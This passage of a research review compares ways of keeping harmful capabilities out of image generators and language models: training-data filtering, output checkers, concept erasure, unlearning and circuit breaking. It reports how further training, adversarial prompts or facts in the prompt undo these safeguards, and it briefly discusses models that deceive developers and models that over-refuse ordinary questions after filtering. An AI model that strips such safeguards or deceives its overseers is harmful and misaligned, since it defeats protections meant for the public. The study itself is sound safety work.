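The filtered model was also less capable. According to *GLIDE*, a model of the same size trained on the full dataset was much better at combining unusual concepts, such as a hedgehog and a calculator. The filtered model still reproduced stereotypes, even though images of people had been removed from its training data. It drew more pink toys for "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys", and its religious places often reflected Western stereotypes. Creţu and colleagues accept that such a filter may be enough to prevent direct misuse, but point out that a model unable to draw people is far less general than any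 commercial one.

For Stable Diffusion 2, released in 2022, Stability AI removed explicit images from the training data but kept images of people. The *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* says that the developers filtered LAION-5B with LAION's NSFW classifier at a threshold of 0.1, much stricter than the 0.5 LAION had suggested. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, as saying, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model."

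Some users called this censorship. Others complained that the model no longer imitated certain artists, but Mostaque attributed that to the model's new text encoder. Because the encoder and the training data changed together, comparing the old and new versions can't isolate the filter's effect.

Even with the filter, Stable Diffusion 2 still produced explicit images in later studies that Creţu and colleagues cite, and its model card describes the filtering as only a partial mitigation. Mostaque answered critics by saying that users could add explicit content back through further training. He considered it much easier to add something to a trained model than to remove it. This is a good reason to filter the data before training, but it also limits what filtering can achieve for an open model.

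### A controlled test of removal

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, isolated the effect of the data by training the same generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. "Unsafe" covers nine categories, including violence, nudity, hate and weapons. Each model produced 10,000 images, 1,000 from ordinary requests and 9,000 from requests designed to elicit unsafe content.

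| Unsafe share of training data | Training images | Unsafe training images | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9 million | 0 | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 7.9 million | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 5% | 8.2 million | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 8.6 million | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1.2% | 1 million | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 9.6% | 1 million | 96,000 | 26.2% |

Removing all the unsafe images, which made up 1.2% of the original dataset, reduced the share of unsafe outputs by about a fifth, from 20.6% to 16.6%. Friedrich and colleagues describe the difference between 1.2% of the training data and 20.6% of the outputs as a 17-fold amplification, which is misleading because the model trained on no unsafe images already reached 16.6%. Most of the unsafe outputs came from the content of the requests and the model's ability to combine elements of safe images.

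On ordinary requests, all the models produced about 1% unsafe images. Filtering therefore helps almost only when someone is trying to get unsafe content. On those requests, the rate was roughly 18% with no unsafe training images and 29% when 9.6% of the training images were unsafe.

When the team removed every image that any of four safety classifiers flagged, 14.7% of the data, the rate fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%, so imperfect labels alone don't explain the remainder. Training on real web pictures, instead of the AI-generated ones in the main experiment, raised the rate to 23.1%, even though no training images were labelled unsafe. Replacing the text encoder with one designed for safety lowered it to 9.6%, a larger improvement than stricter filtering achieved. The team attribute much of what remains to the generator's ability to combine things it has learned.

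In this experiment, filtering did not measurably reduce image quality. But the main filter removed only 1.2% of the images, while the child filter removed more than a quarter of CC3M.

Creţu and colleagues expect child filtering to weaken as datasets grow, because the same detector would leave more child images behind. In the table, however, the same 96,000 unsafe images did more harm among 1 million pictures than among 7.9 million. With the length of training fixed, the harm depended on the share of unsafe images rather than their number. A filter with fixed recall leaves about the same share of child images at any dataset size, so its protection may not weaken as much as they expect. But commercial developers also train larger models for longer, and neither team tested that.

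### Checking finished images

A developer can screen a model's images instead of changing what the model learns. An output checker is a separate classifier that examines each finished image and blocks any it labels unsafe. Like the NSFW classifiers used on datasets, it misses some unsafe images and flags some safe ones, but it can also catch forbidden combinations that never appeared in the generator's training data.

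Safety checkers for generated images vary greatly in accuracy. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe and settled their disagreements. The checker supplied with Stable Diffusion matched their final labels on 59.0% of the images, a research classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and a commercial moderation service on 89.2%. These figures don't give recall, the share of unsafe images that each checker caught.

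Most checkers look for images that are visibly offensive. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests images that are harmful because of what people can do with them, such as forged records or posters giving dangerous medical advice. Eleven current generators refused an average of only 2.45% of 669 requests for such images. Five dedicated safety detectors were then given only the images, and caught between 1.6% and 44% of 500 that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful.

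Removing data before training would not help much with forged documents, because a forged certificate looks like a genuine one, and a developer can't remove every document from a dataset without making the model useless for ordinary documents. Considering the purpose of the image helps more. Llama Guard 4, a detector, caught 14.6% of the harmful images when given only the picture and 43.0% when also given the request.

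Zhu and colleagues did better with a general-purpose model that answered separate questions about an image's content, the harm it could do and how the image would support that harm. This method caught 90.8% of the harmful images and flagged none of 200 harmless ones. With so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, a service that produces a million harmless images a day would wrongly block 15,000 of them.

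### Erasing a concept from a trained model

Concept erasure changes the generator itself. Diffusion models, the most common kind of generator in this research, start from random noise and remove it in steps. At each step the model predicts the noise, written ε(c) when it has a text c and ε(∅) when it has none. The difference ε(c) − ε(∅) represents the influence of the text. One common method trains a copy of the model to predict

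ε(∅) − λ × [ε(c) − ε(∅)]

whenever the text names the unwanted concept, where λ is a positive number. The minus sign reverses the text's influence, so the concept's name now steers the picture away from the concept. This takes far less computation than training a new model on filtered data. But the training directly changes only how the model responds to certain texts, and it may leave much of the underlying knowledge intact.

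Erasure works fairly well on simple tests. According to *M-ErasureBench* (2025), an unedited model drew the target concept 96.1% of the time, while three erasure methods reduced this to between 15.0% and 26.5%. Two of the three became much less reliable against requests designed to defeat them. The third, whose developers had trained it against such requests, remained reliable.

Erasing one concept also makes a model worse at drawing others. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six erasure methods on ordinary objects such as cars and couches. The success rate for drawing the erased object fell from about 92% to between 23% and 35%, but the rate for all other objects also fell, from about 92% to between 53% and 67%. The drop was largest for objects similar to the erased one. Erasing "red car", for example, made it harder for the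 model to draw a red bus.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) reports that methods which remove a concept more thoroughly often do more damage to unrelated concepts. Saha and colleagues' results fit this pattern only loosely, because the method that left the erased object visible most often was also among the worst at preserving other objects.

A test can also miss failures by drawing too few images. Each image starts from different random noise, so a request that gives a safe image once may give an unsafe one the next time. If an erased model still shows the concept in 5% of its images, one image has a 5% chance of revealing the problem, and 20 images have a 64% chance. For this reason, *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) had people check 20 images for each of 100 requests, or 2,000 images per method.

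Erasure may not last either. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary further training unrelated to an erased concept can partly restore it. Their method makes erasure more durable by avoiding changes to the parts of the network that stay most stable during such training. They acknowledge that neither their method nor existing ones of this type can guarantee that a model won't relearn a concept if someone deliberately trains it to.

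### Hosted and downloadable models

The provider of a hosted model keeps control of it and can filter the training data, refuse requests, check every image and replace a checker when someone finds a weakness. If a checker caught 90% of unsafe images regardless of the training data, the share reaching users in the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues would fall from 20.6% to about 2.1% with the checker alone, and to about 1.7% with filtered data as well. For content that checkers recognise, a good checker therefore adds more protection than this amount of filtering. Filtering is still useful as a second layer because it reduces what the checker has to catch, though neither is guaranteed to stop every unsafe image.

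A developer can't guarantee that people who download a model will keep using its output checker. Erasure changes the model itself, but further training can undo it, even by accident. Further training can also reduce the benefhits of removing data beforehand. Friedrich and colleagues found that training their cleanest model further on entirely safe pictures raised its share of unsafe outputs by 8.7 percentage points.

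Removing images from the training data keeps a downloadable model from learning directly from them. For abuse images, this matters because it keeps records of real children's abuse from shaping the model, even though others could later train it to generate such images. Thorn argues that careful filtering of Stable Diffusion 1.5 would probably have had limited effect unless the hobbyists who trained it further had taken the same care.

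Mistakes in an open release are also hard to reverse. Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose training data included abuse images, disappeared from Hugging Face in 2024 after outsiders contacted some of the organisations involved, but copies kept circulating. Thorn now asks developers of open-weight models to clean their data as carefully as they would for a closed system, to document their tests for misuse before release, and to fund research on safeguards that survive later changes to the model.

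## Removal or suppression in language models

Removing data before training might work better for dangerous technical knowledge than for forbidden pictures. An image generator can draw a forbidden scene by combining permitted ones, and a language model can compose an insult from ordinary words, but it can't derive the result of a particular laboratory experiment that way. Researchers have tested this mostly on harmless substitutes, such as general biology or medicine, and compared removal with methods that suppress knowledge in a trained model.

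### Refusal training and unlearning

Refusal training fine-tunes a pretrained model on harmful requests paired with refusals. This takes far less compute than pretraining and can start as soon as someone notices a new danger. But the model keeps the underlying knowledge, so an unusual request may still bring it out, and anyone who downloads the model can train the refusals away.

Unlearning methods try to disable the knowledge itself. One method, RMU, trains a model so that text on the unwanted subject produces random internal activations, while other text produces much the same activations as before. Another, called circuit breaking, makes the activations for unwanted text perpendicular to their original direction. Both change how a model processes a subject, but they may leave much of what it learned in its parameters. Researchers check for this by training the model further on the subject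 and measuring how fast its performance recovers.

### The *Deep Ignorance* filter

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch with and without text related to biological weapons. The team came from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. As a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, they used the subject matter of WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology and genetic engineering. WMDP-Bio comes with 24,453 papers on the target subject and 66,360 on general biology.

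The first stage of the filter is a blocklist, which isn't learned. The team had Llama 3.3, an open language model, extract technical terms from 15,231 of the target papers, and kept 6,178 of the terms. The blocklist flags any document that contains at least two of them. It flagged 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the main corpus, or about 34.5 million.

The second stage is a ModernBERT classifier that the team trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It scores each flagged document in chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. The team set the threshold this low because they preferred removing too much to removing too little.

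Training ended with a shorter phase on a mixture richer in scientific text and instructions. The "strong filter" uses only the blocklist in both phases and removed 9.36% of the documents in the final phase. The "weak filter" uses the blocklist in the main phase and adds the classifier in the final one, where the two together removed 4.96%. Even with the classifier in both phases, building and running the filter took less than 1% of the computation used to train a model.

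### Precision and recall

The team reports precision and recall for the blocklist but not for the classifier. On a test set of papers and web pages, the blocklist caught 98.2% of the relevant documents, and 44.0% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

The blocklist's precision on the web is probably much lower. To get training examples for the classifier, O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 label about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had flagged, and it judged only 11% relevant. If those pages are typical, the blocklist removes about eight irrelevant pages for every relevant one, and only about 1% of the corpus concerns the target subject.

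The 98.2% recall figure mainly describes scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The web pages in the test set all came from those the blocklist had already flagged, so the test can't reveal relevant web pages that the blocklist missed.

Even the weak filter removed some unexpected documents, including a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an article on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably have high false-positive rates.

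### What the filtered models learned

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models given filtered data trained on some of it more than once to reach that total.

The models were hard to test because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing scores 25%. The team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder test of 1,076 questions, in which a model scores each answer separately without being shown the others. The last two columns of the table cover general ability. MMLU is a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, and the average combines it with tests of common sense and reading.

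| Filter | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options scored separately | MMLU | Average of 4 general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier in both phases | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

When the models scored each answer separately, filtering reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing. With the options shown, the filtered models stayed 9 or 10 points above that level, perhaps because they could still rule out implausible answers. The differences between the three filters on WMDP-Bio are small enough to be due to chance.

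Filtering did little damage to general ability, although the strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. The higher average of the model trained with the weak filter comes mostly from one reading test, on which it scored 54.1% and the unfiltered model scored 47.1%. In another of the team's evaluations, the unfiltered model scored 51.9% on that test, so much of the apparent gain may be noise.

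Circuit breaking, applied to the unfiltered model, worked about as well as filtering. It did slightly better when the options were shown and slightly worse when the model scored them separately. On these results, a developer who only wanted to stop ordinary users from getting answers would have little reason to pay for a new pretraining run.

### Training the knowledge back in

The difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on papers about the removed subject, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. According to EleutherAI's blog post about the work, *Deep Ignorance*, all the models improved, but the filtered ones were still noticeably worse than the original unfiltered model. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little training. The team puts filtering's advantage over existing post-training methods at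 more than tenfold.

Further training on Wikipedia articles, without any target papers, also undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Ordinary further training can partly restore erased concepts in image generators too. A company that adapts a downloadable model to its own documents could therefore remove a safeguard by accident.

O'Brien and colleagues describe 10,000 steps as modest in absolute terms, and 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of what the models originally trained on. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing time. As evidence, they cite the WMDP datasets and tests, which cost over $200,000 to make. That sum includes the exam questions, so it overstates the cost of the papers alone.

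The models are also weak by current standards. On the 868 questions, the model trained on unfiltered data scored 43.0%, while Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model of similar size, scored 64.6%. The team tested only multiple-choice knowledge and didn't train the models to follow instructions. The results therefore can't show how well a capable assistant trained on filtered data could help with a long project.

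### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use facts given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of target papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right abstract.

This is a serious limit for systems that can search the web. The team points out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the extra danger may be small where the answer is easy to find. A model could still save that person a lot of time by combining many sources, but the experiment didn't measure this.

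Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely stopped it from using the abstracts, because circuit breaking disrupts how the model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. The combination also resisted some adversarial prompts better than either method alone. But none of the tested models withstood further training combined with information in the prompt.

EleutherAI suggests that a hosted model's ability to use information supplied to it could be helpful. A provider could keep sensitive biological information out of the model and give vetted researchers access to that information through a separate database.

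The team also tried to strengthen filtering by adding documents with false information about the subject. This didn't clearly help and often raised scores on WMDP-Bio. They suspect even the false documents made the models familiar enough with the topic to guess better.

### Anthropic's experiment

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tested a learned filter for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they generated some by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer harmful questions from WMDP and harmless science questions from MMLU. They then compared several classifiers on F1, which combines precision and recall into a score of at most 1.

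Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, scored highest, at 0.96, but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. The team instead used a much smaller model trained for the task, which scored 0.94, and also tried adding Claude as a second check.

The second check made the filter worse. Models trained on the doubly checked data did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because real web documents differ from the synthetic ones used to test the classifier. Fang and colleagues similarly found that CLIP models with higher ImageNet accuracy are not necessarily better at filtering training data.

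Filtering with the small classifier alone reduced accuracy on the harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would give 25%, so the margin above guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose didn't fall significantly, but the mathematics scores were noisy.

Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect than those in *Deep Ignorance*. On the full set of WMDP-Bio questions, which is closer to Anthropic's test, that paper's weak filter reduced accuracy from 52.8% to 41.2% and the margin above guessing by 42%. But Anthropic's unfiltered model had learned little of the material, so there was less for the filter to remove. Chen and colleagues did not test the effect of further training, so their result doesn't show how lasting the reduction is.

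### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph is unwanted. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, using educational web pages and models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

Labelling tokens is difficult because a word such as "virus" can refer to medicine or computers. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They identified 600 medical features. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it weakly activated one and stood next to a medical token. The second rule catches phrases such as "insert the catheter", in which only the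 last word is obviously medical.

Running this procedure on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team used its labels to train a classifier of 224 million parameters that takes account of the words on both sides of a token. They then tried two ways of filtering:

- With masking, the medical tokens stay in the text, but the model doesn't train to predict them.
- With removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never processes it.

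Both methods preserved more biology than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. When asked health questions that required free-text answers, models trained with token filtering were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one answer began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

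Rathi and Radford measure the effect of filtering by how much computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text about as badly as a filtered one. To match their 1.8-billion-parameter model, an unfiltered model needed about a 7,000th of the computation with token removal and about a 30th with document filtering. Their models span a roughly hundredfold range of computation, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the trend below the smallest model. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models, so the direction of the trend is clearer than the exact number.

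### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Filters also miss some unwanted documents, and the model learns from them. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the harm by keeping the unwanted text in the training data and controlling which parts of the model it affects.

Their method reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject, in one experiment 64 of 4,096 neurons and one of 32 attention heads. Training then treats three groups of documents differently:

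- Text labelled as unwanted updates only the reserved parameters.
- Some text labelled as harmless passes through the model with the reserved parameters switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- All remaining text, which may include unwanted documents that the labels missed, trains the whole model as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The method depends on these parameters also learning from documents that the labelling missed. Once they have begun to specialise in the subject, unlabelled text about it mostly updates them too, so setting them to zero also removes much of what the model learned from that text.

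Shilov and colleagues measured this effect with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as unwanted. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The finished model had learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. With a filter that missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens. The leakage was smaller in larger models, though the largest in the comparison had only 64 million parameters.

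In a more realistic test, the team removed knowledge of biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Their method removed more of it than filtering did at the same level of general ability, but needed about 5% more computation to match an unfiltered model's general ability. One training run also produces two models, one with the subject and one without, so a developer could offer the first to vetted researchers and the second to everyone else.

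Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text. Biology also made up nearly 4% of the training tokens, which they say is probably a larger share than dangerous material would make up in practice.

### How much removal slows relearning

All three studies with further-training tests compared removal before training with a post-training method. For this comparison, the first two studies in the table used RMU and *Deep Ignorance* used circuit breaking.

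| Study | Model size | Subject | Method | Further training needed, as a multiple of the post-training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Document filtering | 6.5 to 7 |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Removable parameters | 7 |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Token masking | 3 |
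| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Token removal | 13 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biothreat substitute | Document filtering | More than 10 |

Removal before training lasted longer in every case, but the advantage of document filtering ranges from 1.5 times to more than 10. Differences between the filters may explain part of this range. O'Brien and colleagues discarded many harmless documents to catch nearly all the relevant ones, whereas Rathi and Radford chose a threshold that balanced precision and recall. Medicine is also a much broader subject than the biology in WMDP-Bio, so more of it probably remains in the documents a filter keeps.

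None of these methods makes relearning impossible. In the Wikipedia experiment, the unlearned model regained its knowledge of biology after training on 13 million tokens of biology text, while the filtered models needed 85 to 92 million. Confining biology knowledge to removable parameters gave no more protection than the strictest filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

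### The case for keeping toxic text

A filter that improves the pretrained model can still be a mistake if it makes later safety training less effective, because people use the finished model. There is evidence that this happens with toxic language. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* reports that models trained on filtered data were worse at recognising toxicity. A 2025 study by Li and others found that including some toxic text in pretraining made a model easier to correct afterwards. Rathi and Radford summarise both studies as finding that reducing unwanted content in pretraining can make it harder to train correct refusals.

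The argument for keeping abusive text is strongest for a general assistant. It has to recognise abuse to moderate a forum, to advise someone who has received threats, or to refuse to write abuse itself. If it has seen little abuse, it may miss a politely phrased insult or treat harmless slang as hostile. Keeping the text also avoids a problem with some toxicity filters, which wrongly remove mentions of identity groups.

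O'Brien and colleagues found further evidence for this view when they tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). One had trained on ordinary data and the other on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The table gives the average score for harmful compliance, where lower is safer.

| Test | Ordinary data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
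| Harmful requests without an attack | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Most effective adversarial prompts | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| After further training on harmful answers | 0.54 to 0.55 | 0.56 to 0.57 |

The filtered model was safer when people asked directly for something harmful, but it was more vulnerable to one kind of adversarial prompt and no more resistant to further training. Filtering is only one of four steps in Maini and colleagues' method, so this comparison may not isolate its effect.

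Filtering knowledge can cause a similar problem. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase on ordinary ones. A document filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* might therefore make refusals harder to control. Its team couldn't observe this effect because their models had no chat training.

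### Facts and dispositions

O'Brien and colleagues explain the conflicting results by distinguishing knowledge from propensities, or behavioral tendencies. A technical fact is precise and appears in few documents, so removing those documents can leave a model unable to state it. Rudeness and willingness to comply with harmful requests don't depend on any particular fact. A model can learn the necessary words from novels, news reports and arguments about football, and a little further training can teach it to behave that way.

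Rathi and Radford suggest a similar reason for the difference in refusals. After token filtering, medical terms are unfamiliar to a model, and it can learn to refuse prompts that contain unfamiliar terms. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words in a hostile context, so it lacks this signal. In support of this, their filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text nearly as well as the unfiltered one, but had difficulty telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse questions on a whole removed field, but probably not to refuse questions on only one part of it.

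Model size is a less convincing explanation. The filtered models from *Safety Pretraining* were small, but so were those of Rathi and Radford, and Shilov and colleagues achieved lasting removal of knowledge in a model with only 254 million parameters. Size may still matter for future systems. Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models, but Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that the number of harmful documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models and datasets grow. If so, a filter that misses a fixed share of harmful documents would become less reliable as the corpus grows.

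The distinction between knowledge and propensities remains a hypothesis, because the studies also differ in their data, models and tests. To test it directly, researchers could train two models of the same size on the same corpus, removing toxic text for one and a body of technical facts for the other. They would then give both models the same safety training and measure recognition, refusals and relearning.

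If the hypothesis is right, it also limits what filtering could do about misaligned AI. Chen and colleagues propose removing research papers that describe how an AI system might deceive or sabotage its developers, and documents that encourage it to do so. Removing the papers might make a model less skilled at deception, but the toxicity results give less reason to expect it to become less inclined to deceive. Training data can also pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*.

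### Hosted and open-weight models

The provider of a hosted model can keep toxic text in the corpus, train the model to recognise and refuse abuse, and screen its inputs and outputs. For knowledge that few customers need, such as how to make a weapon, filtering adds protection when those safeguards fail. But filtering may inconvenience biologists and doctors, who need closely related knowledge.

The case for removing dangerous knowledge before release is strongest for open-weight models, because their users can strip out safeguards. The developer must still accept that a well-resourced group could train the knowledge back in or supply it in the prompt. For toxicity, neither removal nor suppression offers much lasting protection once people can train the model themselves.

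Developers say that they filter pretraining data but usually don't explain how. The documents for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Fable 5 are examples. Rathi and Radford cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta as evidence that most leading developers use at least basic safety filtering. EleutherAI lists OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models among those with reported filtering, but says that none of the developers it reviewed described their methods, how much data they removed or the measured effect on the model.

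A developer could provide some of this evidence without publishing a blocklist or a dataset, by training its model further on a removed subject and reporting how much training it took to match an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier papers arguing that strong resistance to such training would be good evidence that a model lacks a capability, which a refusal alone can't establish.
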